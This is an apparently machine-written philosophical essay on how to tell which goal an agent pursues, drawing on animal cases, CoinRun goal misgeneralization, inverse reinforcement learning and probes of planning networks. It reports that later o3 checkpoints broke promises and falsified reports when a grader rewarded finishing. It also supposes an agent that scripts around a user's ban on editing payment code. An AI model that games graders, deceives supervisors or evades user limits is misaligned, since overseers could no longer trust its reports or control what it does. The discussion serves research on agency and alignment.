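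*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the different versions of the test. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, most models recovered well after the same kind of takeover. A model's success under one kind of change therefore did not reliably predict its success under another.

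Menon and colleagues also changed the score. The original adds up purchases over the whole period, so an agent that strays and returns is still penalized for having strayed. Their version measures what the agent currently holds, so the score can return to zero. This is closer to what Nagel meant by persistence.

Some apparent drift has other causes. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow its goal perfectly, but did so consistently once the instructions made clear that its budget included the stocks it already held. An agent that fails at its assigned goal may also be succeeding at another one. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up either.

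*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides drift into two failures that need different fixes. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from the text the model reads at later steps. In *binding drift*, the goal and the thing it concerns are both in the text, but the model no longer connects them. Putting the goal back into the text should fix the first but not necessarily the second.

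### Judging a capable system that fails

Menon and colleagues describe a failure on which the main views of goal-directedness disagree. Several models took over a portfolio of low-emission stocks after the goal had changed to profit. They correctly identified the new goal and invested each new quarter's money in profitable stocks, but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, partly because the same models had recovered fully in other settings.

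By Nagel's definition, these agents aren't directed toward a fully profitable portfolio, because nothing they do compensates for the stocks they inherited. On an attractor view, portfolios with inherited stocks lie outside the basin of that end state. A supporter of the self-maintenance view would say that the agents have failed by the user's standard but not by one of their own, since no portfolio helps keep them in existence. An internalist would require the agents' representation of profit to guide their trades, not just enable them to name the goal, and it seems to guide what they buy but not what they sell. An interpretivist would credit them with whichever goal best predicts their trades, and "make a profit with new money" does so better than "make a profit". Tugby could say that they have the power to pursue profit but the record of earlier trades masks it.

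A few more trials would narrow this down. An experimenter could give the same agent the same stocks without the other model's record. If it sold them, the record had probably stopped it before. If it kept them, the experimenter could check that it was able to sell by asking it only to sell the unprofitable stocks. The experimenter could also reverse the goals, so that the inherited stocks were profitable and the new goal was to reduce emissions. An agent that kept the old stocks in both versions would more likely have a habit of leaving holdings alone than a hidden preference for low emissions. Failure would count strongly against the assigned goal only if the agent had clear instructions, had shown that it could make the sales, and still didn't make them when nothing in the record encouraged it to keep the stocks.

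The torpedo has no successful trials for comparison, but its failures are also evidence about whether it has a goal. If the ship moves from the torpedo's left to its right, the torpedo next turns right instead of left. It turns too far, but toward the ship. The jammed torpedo's movements, by contrast, don't depend on where the ship goes.

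## Whether there is a fact about which end is pursued

In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches at a mousehole, but nothing comes out. The cat could be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals". Tugby also describes it as a problem of underdetermination, because the cat's behaviour doesn't settle which goal it has.

We can't identify the cat's goal just by saying that it would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had been within reach, and nobody thinks it was crouching at the hole to get cream.

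The cat would leave a sofa for cream as readily as it would leave the hole, so its liking for cream doesn't explain why it is crouching there. A better test changes the things the crouching might depend on. Suppose that the cat followed the smell of mice to another hole, but that moving a nearby bird's nest made no difference. The crouching would then depend on mice and not on birds or cream. Even this wouldn't show whether the cat wants a mouse in particular or any small animal, or whether it wants the mouse for its own sake or as food.

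### Rivals, grain and chains

There are three kinds of these doubts about the cat. In the simplest, two different ends fit its behaviour equally well in every case anyone has observed. A cat would behave the same way at a silent hole whether it was trying to catch a mouse or a bird.

It can also be unclear how specifically to describe an end. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks whether a mouse's goal is to eat this piece of cheese, to eat any cheese or to stave off hunger. It also compares winning a tennis match with winning it in under a certain number of minutes. Every quick win is a win, so a player who always wins quickly fits both descriptions. An observer could find out which description is better by watching a match that the player can only win slowly. Rajcic and Søgaard object that someone can always add another condition to a goal, so no series of tests would ever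 be complete. That is true, but an observer can still test any particular condition.

In the third kind, the ends form a chain. A rat presses a lever to get food, and it needs food to stay alive. Pressing the lever, getting food and staying alive could all be ends of the rat at once, so the question is which it pursues for its own sake.

### Why more of the same evidence doesn't help

Suppose each move an agent makes has a probability of 0.95 under either of two possible ends. After a thousand moves, the record is equally probable under both, so an observer has no more reason to prefer one than at the start. A single move with a probability of 0.95 under one end and 0.05 under the other would shift the odds by a factor of 19.

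Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* study this problem mathematically by trying to infer an agent's reward function from its policy. A reward function gives each state a number and so serves as a utility function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) notes that, in a fixed environment, any given policy may fit infinitely many reward functions, and it separates the harmless reasons for this from the serious one.

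Some reward functions differ only in their scale and zero point. If four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. An agent would make the same choices with either set of numbers in every possible environment, so they represent the same goal. No experiment can distinguish between them, or rule out a function that gives every state the same reward, since that function fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh call both problems *representational*.

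*Experimental* ambiguity arises because the agent hasn't faced the right choices. Suppose an agent always picks box A over box B and has never been offered box C. Its choices, however often repeated, show only that A is worth at least as much to it as B. Now suppose new choices show that it ranks C last. Since units don't matter, let A be worth 1 and C worth 0, with B somewhere in between. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between B and a coin toss that gives A or C. If the agent takes B, B is worth at least 0.5. Each further gamble, with the chance of A set at the midpoint of the remaining range, halves that range, so ten gambles locate B's value to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can give actions any consequences needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward function, apart from its units.

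Agents that plan several steps ahead raise a further difficulty, because two of them can have different rewards and still behave identically. Suppose one hiker wants only to reach a mountain hut as quickly as possible, while another also gets a point for every metre climbed and loses a point for every metre descended. Every path from the valley to the hut gains the same height overall, so the points make no difference to the choice and both hikers take the same path. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which changes to a reward function leave the best policies in a task unchanged, and bonuses of this kind are among them. Offering the hikers a choice between a high hut and a low one could reveal the difference. Similarly, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing an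 agent that chooses partly at random in sufficiently different environments reveals its rewards up to a constant.

We don't always need to know which reward function is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For example, a guide who only takes people to one particular hut doesn't need to know which of them enjoy climbing.

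These results also assume that the agent chooses well, or errs in a known way, and keeps the same goal in every environment. Animals may not meet these assumptions. In one of Tugby's examples, the cat's owner offers it salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. The cat's goal has changed with the situation, so its behavior there doesn't show what its goal was before.

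### A coin at the end of the level

An experiment with the video game CoinRun showed that the same ambiguity can affect what a trained agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 levels. The agent starts each level at the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

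Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a simple program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped, which got it in 55.50%. Anything that runs to the right will often run into the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

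Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels, and that a larger share helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Training therefore only had to include some levels in which running to the end didn't also get the agent the coin, rather than every possible coin position.

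"The end of the level" was an ambiguous description of the agent's goal, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours the view that it was moving right.

The network also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and is used to train the part that chooses moves. The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, and the agent moved right, but the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

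The experimenters changed only the levels, so the trained network would already have run past a misplaced coin before anyone tested it. The training record was ambiguous about which end the agent pursued, but the agent's dispositions were much less ambiguous. At least in this case, there was already a fact about which end it pursued, though the evidence was missing before the test.

Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that could learn from very little extra evidence. It explored 50 of the altered levels without receiving any reward, and their algorithm produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for: getting the coin and getting to the right. A person could then look at two pictures and choose between the hypotheses, a choice that supplied a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared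 with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two. Choosing between rival ends can be easy once someone has identified them, but it is much harder to think of every rival that matters.

### Unknown goals and unknown beliefs

A new situation can also mislead an observer who doesn't know what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this with an imaginary medical AI whose known goal is to get the best results it can when choosing between two treatments. It has learned the exact success rates in its usual patients, which are 40% for treatment 0 and 60% for treatment 1. Two in five of its usual patients have good blood pressure.

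Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. The earlier data don't show how the other three in five would respond to treatment with better blood pressure, so the AI could have learned either of two models:

| | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
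| With the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 with the first model and treatment 0 with the second, although its goal is the same. Someone who saw it switch to treatment 0 might wrongly conclude that it had stopped trying to cure people. A test that sets two ends against each other therefore has to control what the agent believes about how to reach them.

### Setting the grader against the developers

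*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) applies a test of this kind to language models. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to get a high score and a model that tries to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The coin and the wall raised the same problem, but these two ends are harder to separate, because the difference depends on what the model believes about the grader.

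The experimenters therefore changed those beliefs. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles, about what different parties prefer, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned, for example, that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership likes single ones, while the other learned the reverse. The documents never described how a model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If both copies use whichever style they believe the grader likes, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

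The experimenters had to give the two parties opposite preferences. In earlier trials, they taught models about only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then read that European law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Learning about the law had changed its beliefs about what the leadership wanted, so the two ends again called for the same style.

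Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model appeared loyal to users but chose their preference because it thought graders would reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. This suggests later versions weren't just more responsive to what they had read about authorities in general.

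Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
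|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the grader rewarded finishing, the early version's odds of breaking a promise were about twice as high, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on the grader, but it comes from a single training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of the coding tasks. The method also gave a doubtful result when tested on models with known targets. A model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the model had moved toward users compared with the original. Still, the result means that the method is more reliable for comparing versions than for judging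 any one version.

A conflict between two ends can show only which has more influence on the model. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models, might have had more influence than the grader. The results also don't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

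### Nearer and further ends

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why this last question is so hard. If an agent's choices affect a further end only through a nearer one, the agent scores at least as high for goal-directedness toward the nearer end as toward the further one. For example, an agent that is goal-directed toward next week's outcomes, and can affect them only through tomorrow's, must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow's.

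For example, suppose eating gives the lever-pressing rat a 90% chance of surviving the month and not eating gives it a 40% chance. A rat that cares only about survival, and values living at 1 and dying at 0, should value eating at 0.9 and not eating at 0.4. A rat that cares only about food might happen to assign them the same values. The two rats would make identical choices, so the goal of getting food explains their behaviour as well as the goal of surviving does. The theorem doesn't apply when the best nearer outcome varies with the circumstances. Someone who cycles to work on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones, for instance, isn't consistently pursuing either cycling or taking the bus.

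To tell whether a system pursues an end or only the means to it, an experimenter has to separate the two. The experiments that made rats ill did this by making the food unappealing while leaving the lever in place. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in a game where an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening a chest earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent had learned to pursue keys as if they were the end, and it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest.

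A system's internals sometimes also give evidence of which end it pursues. Many learning systems store a value for each situation they might be in. Suppose a junction leads to two rooms with no exits, and each situation's value equals that of the best situation the system can reach from it. If the left room has a value of 3 and the right room 5, the junction must have a value of 5. An engineer can set either room's value freely, but the junction's value depends on theirs. The rooms' values therefore represent what the system is after, and the junction's value represents only a way of getting there. This distinction is harder to draw when situations form loops, because no value in a loop is obviously the one from which the others derive.

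An observer can also compare equally capable systems of the same design. Two robots might both gather energy and steel, but then one makes chairs and the other makes tables. Energy and steel are useful for almost any project, so gathering them reveals little about either robot's end. The difference in what they make reveals more, even if neither robot stores a description of a chair or a table.

An experimenter could break the link between a grader's verdict and its consequences by teaching an approval-seeking model that the grader's scores will be thrown away. Højmark and colleagues note that a model seeking approval only as a means has no reason to satisfy graders that can no longer affect anything it cares about. If the model still tried to please the grader, that would be evidence that it valued approval for its own sake, although it might just have a habit of pleasing graders.

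### What could settle the matter

On a counterfactual view, an agent's end is whatever it would pursue in situations where the candidate ends require different behavior. This gives a definite answer for the CoinRun agent, which would run past the coin. It implies that food was never the end of the *E. coli* that swam toward a chemical they couldn't metabolize, which is a less welcome result. The view also needs some way to exclude cases like the salmon, in which the test itself changes the end.

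For an internalist, the cat is pursuing a mouse because it internally represents a mouse. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems don't seem to have such representations. The CoinRun network presents a different problem, since the critic's estimates pointed to the wall while the agent ran through it. An internalist can disregard the critic because it doesn't choose the moves. But that doesn't settle how finely to describe the end, because the cat's inner state might represent mice or anything small that moves.

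The self-maintenance view is most helpful with chains of means and ends, because it treats food and levers as means to continuing to exist. On this view, the bacteria's end was still to sustain themselves, although the attractant didn't help them do so. But the view doesn't distinguish the mouse from the bird, since either would feed the cat, and it gives the CoinRun agent no end of its own.

The remaining answer is that there is sometimes no fact about which end a system pursues. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that several attributions of belief may predict behaviour equally well in every situation of interest, with no "ground truth" about which is correct. It adds that beliefs are still meaningful, but that this limits how precisely anyone can specify them. Rajcic and Søgaard's scepticism about measuring goals is more general, but the CoinRun agent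 is evidence against extending it to every choice between ends. Assuming that the agent's goal was the coin led to a different prediction from assuming that it was the right-hand end of the level, and one of the predictions was wrong.

The case that there is no fact about which end a system pursues is strongest when no possible test could separate two descriptions of the end and nothing inside the system distinguishes them. Suppose a cat can't tell a mouse from a vole and would pounce on either just as readily, for the same reasons. Then there is a fact that the cat is after a small animal and not a bowl of cream, but no fact about whether it is after a mouse or a vole.

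## Whether the route and the inner workings matter

Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card and never go around its edge. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compares them with Romeo. Romeo moves toward Juliet in as straight a line as the filings when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. The filings have a fixed path that may or may not lead to the magnet, but "with the lover it is the end which is fixed".

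James makes the same comparison with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under an upturned jar, although they could escape by going down a little and around the rim. A frog swims up, meets the glass, and explores until it finds the rim. James treats this choice of means as the mark of a mind, but it could also be evidence that something without a mind has a goal.

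Blocking a path distinguishes between two explanations that otherwise predict the same behavior. In open air, the filings would fly to the magnet whether they were just following its pull or trying to reach it. With the card in place, they should stay where they are if they are only following the pull, but go around the card if they are trying to reach the magnet.

Taking a new route isn't enough, though, because a dammed stream does that too. The water rises behind the dam until it spills through the lowest gap in the surrounding hills. Suppose a gap at 4 metres leads into a closed hollow and another at 5 metres leads to the sea. The water goes through the 4-metre gap because it is lower, and would do so even if the hollow and the sea changed places. If Romeo knew which of two gaps led to Juliet, swapping what lay behind them would change which one he climbed through, because his path depends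 on where it leads.

The frog doesn't know where the rim is, so it can't choose its route this way. But it starts exploring because it can't get to the air, and it stops when it gets there. Stirring the pail would free some of the bubbles too, but whether they are trapped doesn't affect the stirring.

Physiologists of James's time applied the same reasoning to parts of an animal. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If an experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere mechanism in the right leg would not move the left. James reports this argument without endorsing it. The argument fails if the spinal cord contains a second reflex that moves the left leg whenever the irritation continues. An experimenter would have to block both routes to distinguish a system with two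 fixed routes from one that chooses its means.

### Two players and a robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a purer case in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). Two programs play noughts and crosses perfectly. One reads the rules and searches possible continuations for the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up the move for each position in a table. They play identically, but only the searching program seems to be trying to win.

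Shah distinguishes the two programs by reversing the rule for winning, so that three in a row loses. Suppose each program has two crosses in a row and the third square is empty. The table still lists the third square, so the program that uses the table completes the row and loses. The searching program avoids that square and still plays perfectly.

This test works only if the searching program receives the new rule; otherwise it would complete the row too. Someone could also build a table that passes. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so a table for the ordinary game needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, and one that also covers the reversed game needs twice as many. With ten rules that could be switched on or off independently, the table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, or about 20 million entries, while the searching program would only have to read ten settings.

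A commenter on *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* argues that if two mechanisms behaved the same in every situation, the difference between them wouldn't matter. The commenter adds that, in practice, mechanisms usually match only in the situations they were trained or tested in. An internalist would reject the first claim. But even someone who accepts it has a reason to look inside a system, because its workings are evidence of what it would do in situations nobody has tried.

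Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that follows a fixed rule. It moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Anyone watching would say it was trying to rid the world of blue objects. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot shoots the hologram every time and never the projector. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens on its camera, it does nothing to remove the lens and starts shooting yellow objects. Even when Alexander gives the robot a human-level intellect that understands holograms but can't control the laser, the robot still shoots the hologram. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor" and isn't minimizing anything.

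The hologram alone doesn't establish this. One commenter imagines a robot that does plan, but represents the world only as a grid of coloured cells. It dislikes blue cells and predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour. This robot would also shoot at the hologram, because it can't represent projectors. To tell the two robots apart, an experimenter has to change something the planner can represent. For example, if the planner learned that shooting a blue cell now turns the cells around it blue, it would stop firing. Alexander's robot would carry on, because it makes no predictions.

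### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change in *Discovering Agents* to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and a 10% chance of being on the left.

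If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter can then move the cheese or change the ice:

| | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Original cheese, but the mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that always heads right would not adapt when the cheese moved or when the ice changed. A mouse that heads for the side more likely to have the cheese would adapt to the first change but not the second. Only a mouse that chooses its direction for its effect would head away from the cheese on the slippery floor.

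Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by supposing that the heater now cools the room. If the dial is at 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the thermostat switches the heater on. The heater cools the room to 16 °C, so the thermostat leaves the heater on, and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat's rule doesn't change when the heater's effect does, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition.

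If the thermostat's designers had known that the machine cooled rooms, they would have adapted by wiring the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too warm. The thermostat *together with its design process* therefore counts as an agent. The same reasoning applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process passes the test. The trained system generally doesn't, because its policy is frozen. Shah similarly accepts that some goal was needed to pick out the moves in the table, though the goal doesn't have to be inside the program.

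The test works only if the system is aware of the change. A person who didn't know the heater had been altered would also switch it on, but would switch it off after noticing the room getting colder. The test therefore depends on whether evidence about an action's effects can reach whatever chooses the action. A language-model agent complicates this because its trained network stays fixed, but it can read a message saying that the "delete" command now only archives files. If it then behaves differently, an observer could say that it has adopted a new policy, or that it has one policy that covers both cases.

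Abel and colleagues' point about the choice of variables applies to the thermostat too. Kenton and colleagues note that if a causal model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the method labels those effects as decisions. If the model left out the designers, the thermostat's wiring would seem to change in response to the heater, and the thermostat would look like the agent.

### From behaviour to inner workings

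Passing enough behavioural tests limits what can be inside a system. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. One can reconstruct the model by giving the agent different goals and using its choices to infer what it expects each action to do. If the agent can achieve every goal up to a planning depth of *n*, the error in the reconstructed model shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the depth halves the error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

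The theorem is about the information in a policy, not how the agent uses it. A table large enough to pass all the tests would contain the same information, spread across its entries, without any lookahead.

Success on a *narrow* set of tasks guarantees much less. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, that had learned to produce routes through a street map. They were good at finding short routes, but their performance deteriorated when the experimenters sometimes replaced a model's next move with another legal one, as a road closure might. A model trained on random walks coped better than models trained on shortest paths, presumably because its training routes covered more of the map's less-used streets.

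In a harsher version of the test, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) replaced the model's choice about three quarters of the time with the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability. The model stopped at the goal on 63.6% of 10,000 rides, made an illegal move on 25.6%, and stopped somewhere else on the rest. The 63.6% probably overstates its ability to recover, because the experimenters allowed only detours from which the goal was still reachable within 100 moves. Late in a ride, the forced moves therefore had to keep the model close to the goal.

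The study also looked inside the network for the cause of the failures and found that the signal recording the model's position had become weak or noisy. When the experimenters corrected this signal, which has no counterpart in James's filings, the model recovered. So at least some of the failures happened because the model lost track of where it was rather than because it lacked a destination.

### A map that may not be guiding the agent

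*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests whether a maze-walking agent's mistakes make sense given its internal representations. The experimenters used 300 mazes, ranging in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from open grids with no interior walls to dense mazes. The agent attempted each one ten times, and a search algorithm computed the best moves for comparison.

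They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to read the contents of each square from the agent's internal activity before the agent started to reason. The probe identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often marked several neighbouring squares as well, and it located walls poorly. The experimenters used its output as a rough map for each step and calculated which moves would have been best if that map were accurate.

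| Mazes | Moves that were best in the real maze | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Densest walls, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five sizes, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes would have been good moves on the decoded map. The experimenters take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of these mistakes must fit the decoded map by chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

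The other columns are harder to reconcile with this explanation. If the agent were acting on the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the real maze does. It predicts them slightly worse, at 82.5% on average against about 87% for the real maze. The experimenters suggest that this is because choosing only one square each for the agent and the goal discards the agent's uncertainty. When they considered several likely squares for each, the maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. But more candidate squares give a move more chances to count as correct, so this is weak support.

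A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once from its activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. But it got all of the next five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The agent's activity therefore contained some information about its upcoming moves, mostly about the next one.

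None of this proves that the agent used the map or the plan. When the experimenters altered a single layer's activity at the places the probes had read, the agent's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the experimenters altered every layer together, either where the agent read the maze or just before it named its move. The decoded map might be a by-product, like the knowledge that overtrained rats still had but didn't act on.

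### Editing a plan

The evidence is better for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

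These paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the network computed. In some levels, the network replaced a short route that wouldn't work with a longer one. The plans also became more accurate when the experimenters made the player stand still for five steps before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They changed its activity so that the squares on the short route represented "never", and the start of the long route represented a move in that direction. An edit counted as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also changed the activity by the same amount in random directions.

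| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same, random edit | Box takes the long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of random edits varied widely, so the smaller differences, such as the one for boxes in layer 1, are less certain. The overall pattern is still strong evidence that the plans guide the network. It also fits James's description of Romeo, because the experimenters changed the route and the boxes still reached their targets.

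Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban network does this. The network stores its future moves in particular channels. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a plan one square at a time. When the plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets an alternative path take over.

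Yet a network like this could fail the test in *Discovering Agents*. Its connections don't change after training, so if someone reversed the controls, it would probably keep planning as if each move still had its old effect. Finding a new route when the old one is blocked and learning that an action has a new effect are separate abilities.

### When the route is part of the end

Depending on one route counts against having a goal only if the goal leaves other routes open. A pilgrim who has vowed to walk to Santiago will turn down a lift, because the goal is to arrive on foot. An observer who thinks the goal is just to be in Santiago will see the pilgrim as stuck on one route, like the filings. But if a flood destroys a bridge, the pilgrim will walk upstream to the next one, since that is another way to arrive on foot.

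This defence could apply to any system. Someone could say that the filings' goal is to press straight toward the magnet, or that the table-reading program's goal is to play whatever its table lists. Shah thinks the second is such a "weird complicated goal" that it may not count, but he admits he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. A limit on complexity would put the line in the wrong place, because it would allow the filings' simple goal and could exclude the goal of following a monastery's complicated rules.

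A better test is whether the system changes what it does in order to keep to the route. The pilgrim buys new boots when the old ones wear out. The program does nothing to protect its table, and if someone overwrites an entry, it plays the new move. A person keeping a promise also passes this test. If Ana has promised to phone a friend at noon in the friend's time zone, and the friend flies three time zones east, Ana calls three hours earlier by her own clock. If her phone is broken, she borrows one. A phone set to dial automatically at noon, Ana's time, would still dial at that hour after the friend had moved.

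A comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* helps to explain the difference. It proposes that a goal explains an action through the action's effect on something else. On this view, "The robot fires in order to fire" explains nothing, because any action trivially brings itself about, while "Ana calls at nine in order to keep her promise" is an explanation, because whether calling at nine keeps the promise depends on where her friend is.

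Ana might still value keeping promises only as a means, perhaps to her friend's good opinion. If she called knowing that her friend would never find out whether she had, that would be evidence that she valued keeping her word for its own sake. The late version of o3, whose honesty depended on the grader, seems to have kept its promises mostly as a means.

A rule can also limit how a system pursues an end without being an end itself. Suppose a user tells a language-model agent to fix a bug without editing the payment code. If the agent tries every permitted repair and reports that none works, its failure doesn't show that it lacked the goal of fixing the bug. If it writes a script to edit the payment code for it, it has found another way around the obstacle, and by James's test alone that would be evidence that it had the goal.

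## Whether an artificial agent's goals are its own

An agent that writes a script to get around a ban on editing the payment code is certainly pursuing a goal, but it isn't obvious whose goal it is. A user gave the instruction, a developer trained the model to follow instructions, and someone else may have written the program that runs the model.

### Three sources of one tendency

*The Shadow Self* (2026) describes a language-model agent as a pretrained model that reasons and decides, connected to several other components. The agent's tendency to end up with working software has three sources.

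The user's instruction sets the agent's particular end. If the user replaces "fix the login bug" with "translate the manual into Welsh", the same model in the same program works toward a different end. Training gives the model the dispositions that make the instruction effective, since a network with random weights would respond to it with gibberish. Training also produces dispositions that no user asked for, such as a habit of retrying failed commands.

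The surrounding program runs the commands in each reply, adds the results to the text, and calls the model again until a reply marks the task as finished or time runs out. With only one call, the agent could try once to fix the bug but couldn't recover from a mistake. Some of the agent's apparent determination therefore comes from a few lines of ordinary code.

An agent that chooses its own tasks still depends on all three. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that takes feedback from a user but sets its own next task. Its choices always stay within limits set by its implementation or its standing instructions, even when those instructions are as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

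### Where the agent ends

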